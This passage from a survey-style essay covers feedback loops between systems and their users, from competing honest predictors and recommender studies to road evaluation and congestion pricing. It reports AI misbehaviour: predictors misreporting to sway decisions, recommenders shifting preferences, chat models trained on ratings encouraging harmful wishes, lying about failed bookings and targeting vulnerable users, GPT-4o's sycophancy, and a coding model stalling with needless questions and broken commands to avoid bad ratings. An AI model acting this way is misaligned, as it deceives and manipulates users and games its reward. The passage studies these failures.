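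The hospital might instead ask what would happen with and without extra care. If the predictor honestly answered that 20 percent of patients would die with it and 90 percent without it, the hospital would give the care. The predictor's expected error would then be 0.16, because a 20 percent risk still leaves some uncertainty. If it falsely claimed that 95 percent would die with extra care, the hospital would withhold the care, and the predictor's expected error would be only 0.09. Nobody would discover the lie, because no patient would get the care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker using a single predictor and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can't ensure both honest answers and the best choice.

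Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than the other. If both give the false forecast about extra care, they make the same error and each scores zero. If one switches to the accurate forecast of 20 percent and the hospital acts on the more favorable forecast, the patients get the care. The accurate predictor then scores (0.95 − 0.20)², about 0.56, so it is not stable for both to give the false forecast. A predictor also gains nothing by steering the hospital toward a more predictable choice, because that makes the task equally easy for its rival.

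Hudson proves that when predictors compete this way, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning no predictor can gain by changing only its own answers. In every equilibrium, the hospital makes the choice it would make if it knew the truth, though predictors may still misreport, within limits, on the options the hospital rejects. Hudson also shows that only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work without rewarding particular outcomes, so developers are unlikely to get honest incentives by accident.

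The proofs assume that the predictors all know the true probabilities and that the hospital sticks to its decision rule when the predictors disagree. Two copies of the same model could share a mistake, and competition would not expose it. The options must also be specific enough. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so the predictor can still influence what the diner orders.

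Hudson tested the method on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and trained models with a reward for influencing the decision. With a single predictor, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all the actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When predictors competed, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model also removed learned manipulation faster than ending the reward for it. Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the experiment, so the results are evidence about the remedy but don't show how often predictors learn to manipulate.

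### Recommenders that plan ahead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic recommenders with ones trained to maximize engagement over many steps. The simulated users gradually come to prefer what they expect to be shown. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

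The table shows users' total engagement with the items they chose. It also shows the value of those items under the preferences users started with, and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues treat random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
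|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained to respect all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by almost a third, but users ended up with items they would earlier have found worthless. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far and only as a side effect. The recommender that planned ahead used this influence to increase engagement.

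Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real users may respond differently. They assumed how recommendations change people and observed how recommenders trained over each of the two horizons exploited that change.

### A campaign to get viewers to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that tracked users of one of China's largest short-video platforms after a change in their recommendations. During a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted short clips of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it ranked the clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

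Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent. Only 18 percent of the treatment group got a clip, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on the users the campaign reached must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that those users' late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks later, late-night use in the whole treatment group was still 3.6 percent higher.

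They argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The clips supplied that data, the recommender updated its estimate of these users' tastes, and their feeds became more engaging. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in the treatment group's recommendations was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group's, and the share of books was 2.4 percent lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most.

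Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment shows that the campaign changed what people watched and what the platform later recommended to them. Luo and colleagues inferred the model's update from the changed feeds, without observing the model itself. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later might have seen a different mix of videos even without an update. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent after the campaign, far less than games, and an update does not easily explain this.

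Even if Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender detected a taste that users already had rather than giving them a new one. It also needed no incentive to defeat the campaign, because ranking videos by how much people were likely to watch and like them was enough.

Evidence on whether recommenders change people's views is mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that even large experiments have produced opposite results, and that some found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. Online experiments are usually too short to detect slow changes. Simulations can run for any length of time, but their results depend on assumptions about users.

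### Chat models trained on users' ratings

Companies can train a chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, as well as on the judgments of paid raters. The user ratings are free, and the model often has information about the user who gives them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could go wrong with this kind of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

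| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To claim the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made it |
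| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviors within a few rounds. Larger models, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Only the advice setting directly rewards the model for changing what people do. In that setting, the simulated user acts between two messages, and a pleasant result improves the next rating. In the therapy and political settings, the model writes one reply and learns to tell people what they already want to hear. The booking setting rewards the model for making the user believe something false.

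None of this required long-term planning, because the conversations were only one or two turns long. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but the training was unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. Their experiments therefore don't confirm for chat models what Carroll and colleagues found for simulated recommenders.

In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background information didn't describe these users as gullible.

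All the users in these experiments were language models following instructions. Real people might give a low rating to a therapist that recommends drugs, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that training on real users would be costly and possibly unethical, and that the 2 percent result makes realism less important, since a few users with bad rating habits would be enough to produce the harmful behavior. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

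The reply is convincing for flattery, since some people surely do reward it. It is weaker for the advice setting, where the result depends on how people act on advice and feel afterward. Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones, so a model might find it harder to recognize a vulnerable 2 percent. The experiments show how ratings change a model, but how people rate answers and how a model changes people are assumptions.

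### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

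This is good evidence that a developer can train a worse model by following users' ratings, although OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. It is not evidence of a complete loop, because OpenAI published no measurements of whether the model changed its users or whether any users it changed then gave different ratings.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy now and regret later. But a model can also increase long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy, as the simulated recommenders did.

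Some sycophancy appears without training on users' ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected. Every version with further training did drop answers, and when the user suggested an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

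That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so finding the behavior in every such version doesn't show that ratings caused it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how ratings could contribute. If raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views, a reward model trained on their choices will score such answers higher, and the chat model will learn to produce them.

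### Retraining on users every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on the behavior of real users. In about five hours, it turns their interactions into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. According to a summary by daily.dev, the method made programmers keep the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

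The model also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work, by issuing broken commands and by putting off edits with unnecessary questions. People's behavior demonstrably changed a deployed model, and the changed model then produced the next round of data.

An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as a programmer types, made 21 percent fewer suggestions after similar training, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers gave it the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, they accepted only about 1 percent more in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the increase in the rate therefore came from withholding suggestions people would have rejected. That helps anyone tired of dismissing them, and it doesn't require programmers to change their behavior.

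Programmers may nevertheless be adapting to these models, for instance by learning which phrasings work or by accepting code they would once have rewritten. Either habit would improve the figures, and Cursor's training would reward the model as if it had improved.

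## How to detect that a system is changing what it measures

Cursor's acceptance figures would improve if its model wrote better code, but also if programmers became less demanding. An evaluator needs a counterfactual baseline to tell which happened. British road evaluators lacked a sound baseline for about twenty years, and they reported no sign of induced traffic for most new roads.

### Comparing new roads with old forecasts

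Since 2002, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main trunk roads, has evaluated its large schemes after they open. Goodwin explains that until 2024 it compared the traffic on a finished road with the original forecast and counted traffic above the forecast as a sign of induced traffic. Every two years or so, the company published combined results that didn't name the schemes or estimate the size of the effect. A large and growing majority of schemes showed no signs of induced traffic.

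The trouble was that the forecasts had assumed too much traffic growth everywhere, with or without new roads. An invented example shows the consequence.

| Invented example | Vehicles per day |
|---|---|
| Before widening | 50,000 |
| Forecast after widening (30% background growth, no induced traffic) | 65,000 |
| Estimate without widening (10% growth, as on similar unimproved roads) | 55,000 |
| Observed after widening | 62,000 |

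By the old method, traffic is 3,000 below the forecast, so there is no sign of induced traffic. Goodwin's correction is to compare the road with similar roads that nobody improved. By that method, widening added 7,000 vehicles a day, or 13 percent. The two results differ because

observed − forecast = induced traffic − overestimate of background growth,

which here is −3,000 = 7,000 − 10,000. The old method misses any induced traffic that is smaller than the forecasting error. It can also err the other way. If the forecasters had expected only 5 percent background growth, it would have put induced traffic at 9,500.

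British officials made this second point themselves in the early 1990s, when traffic on new roads was exceeding the forecasts. They told SACTRA, the government's advisory committee, that the cause was a 1984 national forecast that had been too low, and suggested adjusting for it. When later forecasts turned out too high, nobody made the matching adjustment.

Comparing observed traffic with a more accurate forecast would not have shown how much traffic was induced. Over time, more of the forecasting models allowed for induced traffic, including all those for schemes opening after about 2015. If such a forecast is exactly right, observed traffic equals the forecast however much of it is induced.

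Critics writing for the countryside charity CPRE pointed out the missing baseline in 2006 and again in 2017. The second group, Sloman and colleagues, compared a sample of schemes with unimproved roads in the same regions and found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. In National Highways' *POPE Methodology Manual* (2024), the company adopted essentially the same approach. Evaluators now take the traffic from before construction, scale it by the growth on that type of road in that region, and compare the result with what they observe. (The manual describes the earlier practice differently from Goodwin, as a comparison of traffic before and after with some commentary on background trends. That isn't a counterfactual baseline either.)

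### What changed in February 2026

In February 2026 National Highways published a backlog of evaluations, nearly all of which, Goodwin reports, still used the old method. The exception he found covers two stretches of the M1 motorway in Derbyshire and South Yorkshire, where the company had turned the hard shoulder into a permanent fourth lane by 2017. National Highways' *M1 junctions 28 to 31 and junctions 32 to 35a* compares growth on the road with both the forecast and the background trend. Between 2013 and 2022, traffic grew by 6 percent in Yorkshire and the Humber and by 10 percent in the East Midlands.

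| Stretch of the M1 | Forecast growth, 2013–2022 | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions 28 to 30 | 21–24% | 5–8% |
| Junctions 31 to 32 | 21% | 17% |
| Junctions 32 to 35a, northbound | 14–15% | 6–8% |
| Junctions 32 to 35a, southbound | 11–12% | 1–9% |

Traffic was below forecast on every stretch, so the old method would have found no induced traffic anywhere. The new method also attributes little or no growth to the project on most of the route. But between junctions 31 and 32, traffic grew 7 to 11 percentage points more than regional trends. That short stretch was part of a separate scheme, which opened in 2014 on a section that was already wider.

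National Highways calls this measure of growth qualitative, with good reason. The pandemic was still affecting traffic in 2022, and the company compared a full year of data from before construction with a single month afterward. The baseline also assumes that traffic on the old M1 would have grown at the regional rate, but a full road can't carry more traffic. The company writes that many motorway sections with this kind of conversion could not otherwise have carried today's traffic at the busiest times. If that was true here, the baseline is too high and the measure leaves out some induced traffic.

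The evaluation's estimate of travel times has a related problem. It assumes that trip times in 2022 without the project would have been within nine seconds of those in 2013. If traffic would have grown by 6 to 10 percent without the project, the unconverted motorway should have become slower, and the project saved more time than estimated. If the motorway was too full for traffic to grow, the project induced more of today's traffic than estimated. The evaluators would need to use one of these assumptions for both estimates.

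National Highways lowered its assessment of the scheme's value for money from "high" to "low" on the southern stretch and "medium" on the northern one, mainly because drivers had saved less time than forecast. Goodwin notes that none of the new evaluations calculates how much of the lost benefit was due to induced traffic. He still considers the M1 report a proof of concept, and recommends recalculating induced traffic for all of the roughly 100 schemes evaluated since 2002, naming each one. Official guidance accepts traffic models that are within 15 percent of observed flows, so induced traffic of 10 percent, which is common, is easy to miss on one road, but averaging across a hundred schemes should reveal it.

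### From before-and-after studies to lotteries

Evaluators can choose among several designs. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it compares | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | One place at two times | Anything else that changed in between |
| Comparison sites | The change there and the change in similar places | Places that would have diverged anyway |
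| Staggered rollout | Places that already have the system and places still waiting | An operator who starts where it expects the most growth |
| Instruments | Places that got more or less of the system for unrelated reasons | A reason that also affects the outcome directly |
| Switching off | The same place with and without the system | Seasons, and habits that outlast the system |
| Randomization | Groups chosen by lottery | Effects that spread from one group to the other |

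In the invented road example, a before-and-after study would attribute all 12,000 additional vehicles to the widening. Comparison sites remove the 5,000 that would have come anyway:

effect = change on the improved road − change on similar roads.

This comparison works only if both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, but highway agencies tend to widen roads where they expect more growth. A staggered rollout reduces this problem because every place in the comparison eventually gets the system, and randomizing the order reduces it further. Instruments, such as the old route maps that Duranton and Turner used, rely on historical chance instead of a random draw.

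Switching a system off tests its effect directly, without relying on a comparison between similar places. But a single shutdown is still only a before-and-after comparison, so a careful study with good comparison sites can be more convincing. Switching the system on and off many times, on randomly chosen dates, makes the test a randomized experiment.

Better data can also strengthen a weak study design. A traffic counter records a car but not where its driver would otherwise have gone. The Department for Transport's *Deepening the Understanding of How to Address Induced Travel* (2020), written by consultants, therefore recommended a pilot study with mobile phone data to see whether drivers on a new road had changed their route, destination or way of traveling. It also recommended statistical studies across many areas, since each approach covers weaknesses of the other.

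### Minnesota turns off 430 ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic light at a freeway entrance that spaces out the cars joining the freeway. This makes merging safer and keeps freeway traffic just below capacity, but it moves the queue onto the ramp. By 2000 the Minneapolis–St. Paul area had about 430 ramp meters along 210 miles of freeway.

In streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), transport researcher David Levinson recounts how freeway ramp meters became the Twin Cities' main transport controversy. Some drivers waited more than 20 minutes to get onto the freeway, and a state senator campaigned to turn the meters off. The engineers in charge predicted a catastrophe if that happened. They did not consider ramp delay an important measure because they were sure that faster freeways reduced total delay. The state transport department commissioned university studies, including computer simulations,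 but in May 2000 the legislature insisted on a real shutdown of at least four weeks.

The Minnesota Department of Transportation hired outside consultants, who describe the experiment in *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). They collected data for five weeks with the meters working normally, from September 11 to October 15. On October 16 the department set all the meters in the region to flashing yellow and left them that way until December 8. The consultants skipped the first week to let drivers adjust, then measured for another five. They concentrated on four freeway corridors and some parallel streets, and surveyed about 750 travelers by telephone in each period.

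| Peak period | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait at a metered ramp | 2.3 minutes | Almost none |
| Drive along about nine miles of freeway | About 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes longer |
| Crashes on metered freeways and ramps | 261 | 476 |

Freeway traffic fell by 9 percent on average and by 14 percent at the busiest times. A driver who had previously waited at a ramp and then drove nine miles lost only about 12 seconds overall. But just 54 percent of peak travelers had regularly encountered a working meter, and the average freeway trip was more than twice as long as the test stretches. Many people therefore lost five minutes or more on the freeway without saving any time at the ramp.

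The crash figures show how much a baseline can matter. Crashes rose by 82 percent, but they always increase as the days shorten and the weather worsens. Based on earlier years, the consultants expected 377 crashes in the second period even with the meters on. There were 476, or 26 percent more, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect look about three times as large.

The consultants valued the meters, which cost $2.6 million a year to run, at about $40 million a year. Shorter average trips accounted for only $0.2 million. More predictable trips contributed $25 million and fewer crashes $18 million, while extra fuel use cost $8 million. The engineers were right that the meters helped, but nearly all of the measured benefit came from safety and reliability.

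It is unclear where the missing 9 percent of traffic went. The consultants found no significant increase on the parallel streets they watched and no significant shift to public transport. For example, one section of southbound I-35E lost 2,412 vehicles in the morning, while two parallel streets gained a total of 233. The consultants think most of the other vehicles traveled earlier or later, or took local streets where nobody counted traffic.

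Traffic also may not have settled when the experiment ended. Levinson and Sheikh (2002), in *Traffic Equilibration*, expected week-to-week changes in traffic volume to shrink as drivers got used to the shutdown, but the changes grew.

### A good result and a new objective

The meters had passed their test, but only 10 percent of drivers surveyed on the corridors during the shutdown wanted them back as they had been. About 70 percent wanted them modified, and 20 percent wanted them off for good. The consultants recommended balancing rush-hour traffic flow against safety and the public's tolerance for ramp queues.

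In December 2000 the department turned most of the meters back on, but for only four hours a day and with shorter red lights. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation*, freeway speeds in 2001 were 5 to 10 percent lower than in 2000. Crash rates in the first seven months were 15 percent higher than in the same months of the previous three years. The department then set new goals that nobody should wait more than four minutes at an ordinary ramp, or two minutes when changing freeways, and that queues should not back up onto local streets. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, in March 2002 it began to introduce automatic timings that respond to ramp queues as well as freeway traffic. The four-minute limit later appeared in state law, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation (2009).

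A later evaluation for the Minnesota Department of Transportation found that the new strategy was beneficial overall but that shortening ramp delays had made the freeways perform worse. The state accepted this because the old objective had given too little weight to the people waiting on the ramps. The shutdown had measured the meters' effects, but deciding how much a long wait should count was a political choice.

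### When the comparison group changes too

A comparison group is useful only if the system doesn't affect it. On a road network, changing one road often affects traffic on others, a problem statisticians call interference. Suppose a city widens one of two parallel roads, 3,000 drivers a day switch to it and nobody makes a new trip. Daily traffic rises by 3,000 on the widened road and falls by 3,000 on the other. An evaluator who uses the other road as the comparison site will subtract −3,000 from 3,000 and report 6,000 induced trips a day, when the true number is zero.

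One remedy is to choose comparison roads far enough away that their drivers won't switch to the new road. Another is to count traffic across a screenline, an imaginary line that cuts through the improved road and its alternatives, so that drivers who switch between them don't change the total. National Highways uses screenlines to look for rerouting, but on the M1 it had too little data from surrounding roads to tell whether the project had affected them. Wide screenlines also make new trips harder to detect, because 3,000 trips are a much smaller share of 500,000 than of 50,000.

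Minnesota turned off every ramp meter in the region, which avoided the problem of contaminated comparison ramps but left the study with no comparison group. Effects still spread beyond the area the study measured. People reported much worse congestion on some freeways that had never had meters, and the consultants left this out of their estimate of benefits.

Interference can also make the results of a small randomized trial differ from those of full deployment. In the earlier two-route example, an app's advice halved its followers' travel time when 10 percent of the long-route drivers followed it, but doubled their travel time when 60 percent did. Randomizing individual drivers would not reveal this, because each driver's travel time depends on how many others get the same advice. The operator could instead randomize whole cities, or give everyone in a city one version of the app on some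 days and another on others.

### What a short trial misses

An experiment that lasts a few weeks would miss most slow responses, such as the growth in car ownership that Amedi found in Israeli cities. It would miss even more if people knew it was temporary, as they did during the eight-week shutdown in Minnesota, because few people would sell a house in response to a short-term change.

SACTRA concluded that induced traffic may double between the first and fifth years after a road opens. If people complete the same share of their remaining adjustment each year, that doubling implies the following pattern.

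| Time since opening | Share of full response |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 10% |
| One year | 48% |
| Three years | 86% |
| Five years | 96% |

Real responses won't follow such a smooth curve, because people reroute early and relocate later. But the calculation suggests how much a short trial could underestimate the eventual effect.

National Highways used to evaluate road schemes after one year and again after five. It now evaluates them once, typically after three years, because one year often didn't provide enough data. Its *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026) keeps this schedule. Goodwin objects that a single measurement can't show whether the response to a scheme is still growing, and evaluators need to know how that response changes over time to add up a road's benefits over several decades.

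The longer a study runs, the more unrelated events can affect its results. The five-year evaluation of the M1 gave drivers plenty of time to respond, but a pandemic began before the evaluation ended. A good comparison group is therefore even more important in a long study than in a short one.

### Low error on fresh data

Engineers often monitor a deployed predictor by comparing its forecasts with new outcomes. A rising error is a sign that something has changed, but the error can be low even when the model is changing people's behavior. In the earlier click example, the stable model predicted click rates exactly, even though it had raised them among sports fans.

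Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show when such influence produces errors. Let x stand for what the operator knows about a person and ŷ for the prediction, and suppose the outcome is

y = g(x) + αŷ + random noise,

where α is the strength of the influence. An operator fits a model to outcomes it collected while an old model was in use, then deploys a new one. For squared loss, their result implies that the fitted model's average error rises by

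α² × (the average squared difference between the old and new predictions).

Once retraining no longer changes the predictions, the increase in error is zero, however large α is. Monitoring the model's error is therefore most likely to reveal a feedback loop while the predictions are still changing.

### Learning from logged predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose recording each prediction alongside the person's features and the eventual outcome. The operator can then train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the prediction. If this works, the second model can estimate the same person's outcome under a different prediction before anyone deploys a new model.

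Logging alone isn't enough to detect whether predictions affect outcomes if the features completely determine the prediction. Suppose a lender's predicted risk ŷ always equals a borrower's debt score x, and the true risk of default is 0.6x + 0.4ŷ. Because ŷ and x are always equal, the records fit this formula, x alone, and ŷ alone equally well. The prediction has no effect in the second formula and fully determines the risk in the third, and collecting more records of the same kind can't show which formula is right.

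In experiments with American census data and simulated responses, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that using logged predictions in this situation could even make forecasts worse. The second model, which was trained with the predictions, attributed everything to them and forecast outcomes under a new model less accurately than a model trained without them.

The video platform could distinguish the two explanations by randomly varying its predictions. It could treat a random half of its sports fans as 60 percent likely to click and the other half as 70 percent likely, and set the video's prominence accordingly. By the formula in the earlier example, 62.5 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second would click. Raising the prediction by ten points would therefore raise the click rate by 2.5 points, which gives the correct sensitivity of 0.25. With about 6,000 fans in each group,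 a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The platform could then use the sensitivity to calculate the optimal model without trying it first.

In the census experiments, even a little random noise in the predictions was enough to detect their effect. But randomization can be unacceptable where predictions have serious consequences. A bank would have to set interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently rules this out.

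"Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions" identifies two situations in which an operator can measure the effect of its predictions without randomizing them. In the first, predictions fall into categories, such as a bank's labels of high and low risk. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in defaults there reveals the effect of the label. In the second, the deployed model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If default would otherwise rise in a straight line with debt, but the bank's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the defaults must come from the predictions. Both methods assume that the effects of the features and of the prediction simply add up, at least if the operator wants to draw conclusions far from the cutoff. The second also requires knowing that the underlying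 relationship is simple, which the operator may have no way to check.

Interference, where a prediction about one person affects someone else's outcome, limits all of these methods. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume it doesn't occur, which is more plausible for loans than for navigation apps or videos that spread among friends.

### Historical risk and deployment risk

In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) applies similar reasoning to financial markets, where traders move the forecasted prices by acting on the forecasts. He defines historical risk as a model's expected loss when nobody acts on its forecasts, and deployment risk as its expected loss when people do. The feedback gap is the difference between the two.

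Schmitt proves that historical data alone can't reveal this gap. In his simplest model, the next price change is

y = μ(h) + βa + random noise,

where h is the market's history, a is the action taken on the forecast and β is the effect of that action. In historical data from before anyone used the model, a is always zero, so any value of β fits equally well. A highway agency is in the same position if it has only traffic counts from before a road was widened.

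The gap can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Schmitt's example, one forecaster follows a signal at full strength and another follows it at a quarter strength. Trading on the forecast pushes the price the other way. The table gives the expected squared error that his formulas imply when nobody trades on a forecast and when trading is heavy (an adoption intensity of 1).

| Forecaster | Nobody trades on it | Heavy trading |
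|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.25 | 2.07 |
| Quarter strength | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The cautious forecaster becomes the better one once adoption exceeds 0.44. A benchmark that tests only on past prices would still choose the other.

The numbers are illustrative, and Schmitt doesn't estimate the gap in any real market. He shows that historical tests are adequate when the actions are small or the market hardly reacts to them. A simple model that controls a lot of money can have a larger gap than a complex one that trades very little. Where the gap might be large, he recommends that developers report how performance changes with adoption, and measure it using randomized or staggered actions or instrumental variables, much as road evaluators do.

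### Measuring a platform's influence from outside

A regulator may want to know how much a company could change people's behavior, whether or not it has done so. In 2022 Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced performative power for this purpose. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a firm with a lot of it can steer people toward whatever is more profitable for the firm. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the company took action f. Performative power is

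the maximum over all available actions f of the average over people u of the distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Suppose a search engine could swap its first two results, and that 15 of every 100 users would then click a different link. If the distance is 1 for a changed click and 0 otherwise, the engine's performative power is at least 0.15. Testing a single action gives only a minimum, because some other rearrangement might change more clicks.

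Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt carried out such a test in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results on volunteers' screens, as if the search engine had changed its ranking, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. The extension did the randomizing, so they didn't need the search company's cooperation. They could measure how much a result's position affected whether people clicked it, but showing that clicks in turn change the ranking requires evidence from inside the company.

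## How cities and AI developers correct these loops

When people's responses spoil a system's results, its operator can change the price people pay, the capacity available, the system's objective, how fast it updates or how many people it reaches. Cities have tried changing price and capacity at full scale. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from theory and simulations, and from a few experiments on social media.

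### A charge equal to the delay

In the earlier two-route example, 3,624 drivers settle on the short route and 3,376 on the long one, and both routes take 21 minutes. A driver has no reason to prefer either, but the choice matters to everyone else. Under the standard delay formula, one more car on a route adds a total delay to the other cars of

0.6t₀(v/c)⁴.

That is 44 minutes on the short route and 4 on the long one. If one driver moved to the long route, the others would save 40 minutes in total. Nobody moves, because the driver who moves gets none of the saving.

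A toll equal to the value of the delay a driver causes others makes the driver take that delay into account. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) traces this idea to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 and credits William Vickrey with applying it to congested roads. Total travel time is lowest when a driver's own time plus the delay to others is the same on both routes. This happens with 2,868 drivers on the short route, where each delays the others by 17.3 minutes, and 4,132 on the long one, where each delays the others by 9.3 minutes. Because the number of drivers is fixed, only the difference between these delays matters, and a toll worth 8 minutes on the short route is enough. If every driver values a minute at 30 cents, the toll is $2.40.

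| | No toll | $2.40 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the short route (minutes) | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Time on the long route (minutes) | 21.0 | 22.3 |
| Average time (minutes) | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| Time plus toll, for every driver (minutes) | 21.0 | 22.3 |

The last row shows why tolls are unpopular. The average trip is two minutes shorter, but every driver is 39 cents worse off until the city spends the money. The toll raises 98 cents per driver, so each driver would end up about 60 cents better off if the city returned the money equally. In reality, people value their time differently, so those in a hurry may gain even without a refund, while those for whom $2.40 is a lot of money lose the most.

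The toll also has to match the delay after drivers have adjusted to the toll. If a city charged for the 40-minute difference it measures today, it would set the toll at $12. Everyone would then take the long route, and the trip would last 39 minutes.

### Stockholm turns its charge on, off and on again

From January to July 2006, Stockholm tested a charge on drivers entering or leaving the inner city, and it made the charge permanent in August 2007. Prajapati cites a 2014 overview by the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson, who found that traffic fell by about 20 percent during the trial and that the reduction persisted once the charge was permanent. Between the two periods, when there was no charge, traffic rose most of the way back to its old level.

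This sequence is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison, because an unrelated trend would have had to start, reverse and start again on the dates when the city changed the charge.

The lasting effect is consistent with the evidence on induced demand. New drivers fill a widened highway because it gives them a faster trip for free, but they have to pay to use the space that the toll clears in central Stockholm. Some people probably did start driving there because the streets were faster, and the 20 percent drop already takes them into account.

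### New York since January 2025

On January 5, 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street, or $2.25 at night. Drivers who stay on the riverside highways don't pay. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, collects the toll and spends the revenue on public transport. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) gives these results for the first nine or ten months.

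| Measure | Change | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | −11% | October counts from 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the season |
| Distance driven in the zone | −7.1% | Same months of 2024 |
| Daytime speed in the zone | +4.6% | Same months of 2024 |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | +23% | Same months of 2024 |

(The figures for entries and daytime speed include the toll-free highways.)

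Some drivers changed what time they traveled. On weekdays, the only hour with more entries than before was 4 to 5 a.m., just before the daytime price begins. The shift appeared among private vehicles but not trucks or taxis.

The gain in weekday speed shrank from 8.6 percent in March to 2.1 percent in October, but this may not mean that traffic was returning, because entries in October were still 11 percent below the baseline. Comparing speeds with 2024 also measures the toll's effect accurately only if speeds would have stayed the same without it. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* calculates from taxi and Uber records that speeds in the zone fell by an average of 5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. If speeds would have fallen another 5 percent without the toll, the 4.6 percent gain means that traffic was about 10 percent faster than it would have been (1.046/0.95 = 1.10).

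Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. They used Google Maps data and built their baseline from speeds in other American cities. Their estimate nearly matches the previous figure, which was reached by a different method, and this makes it more likely that the toll caused a gain of about this size.

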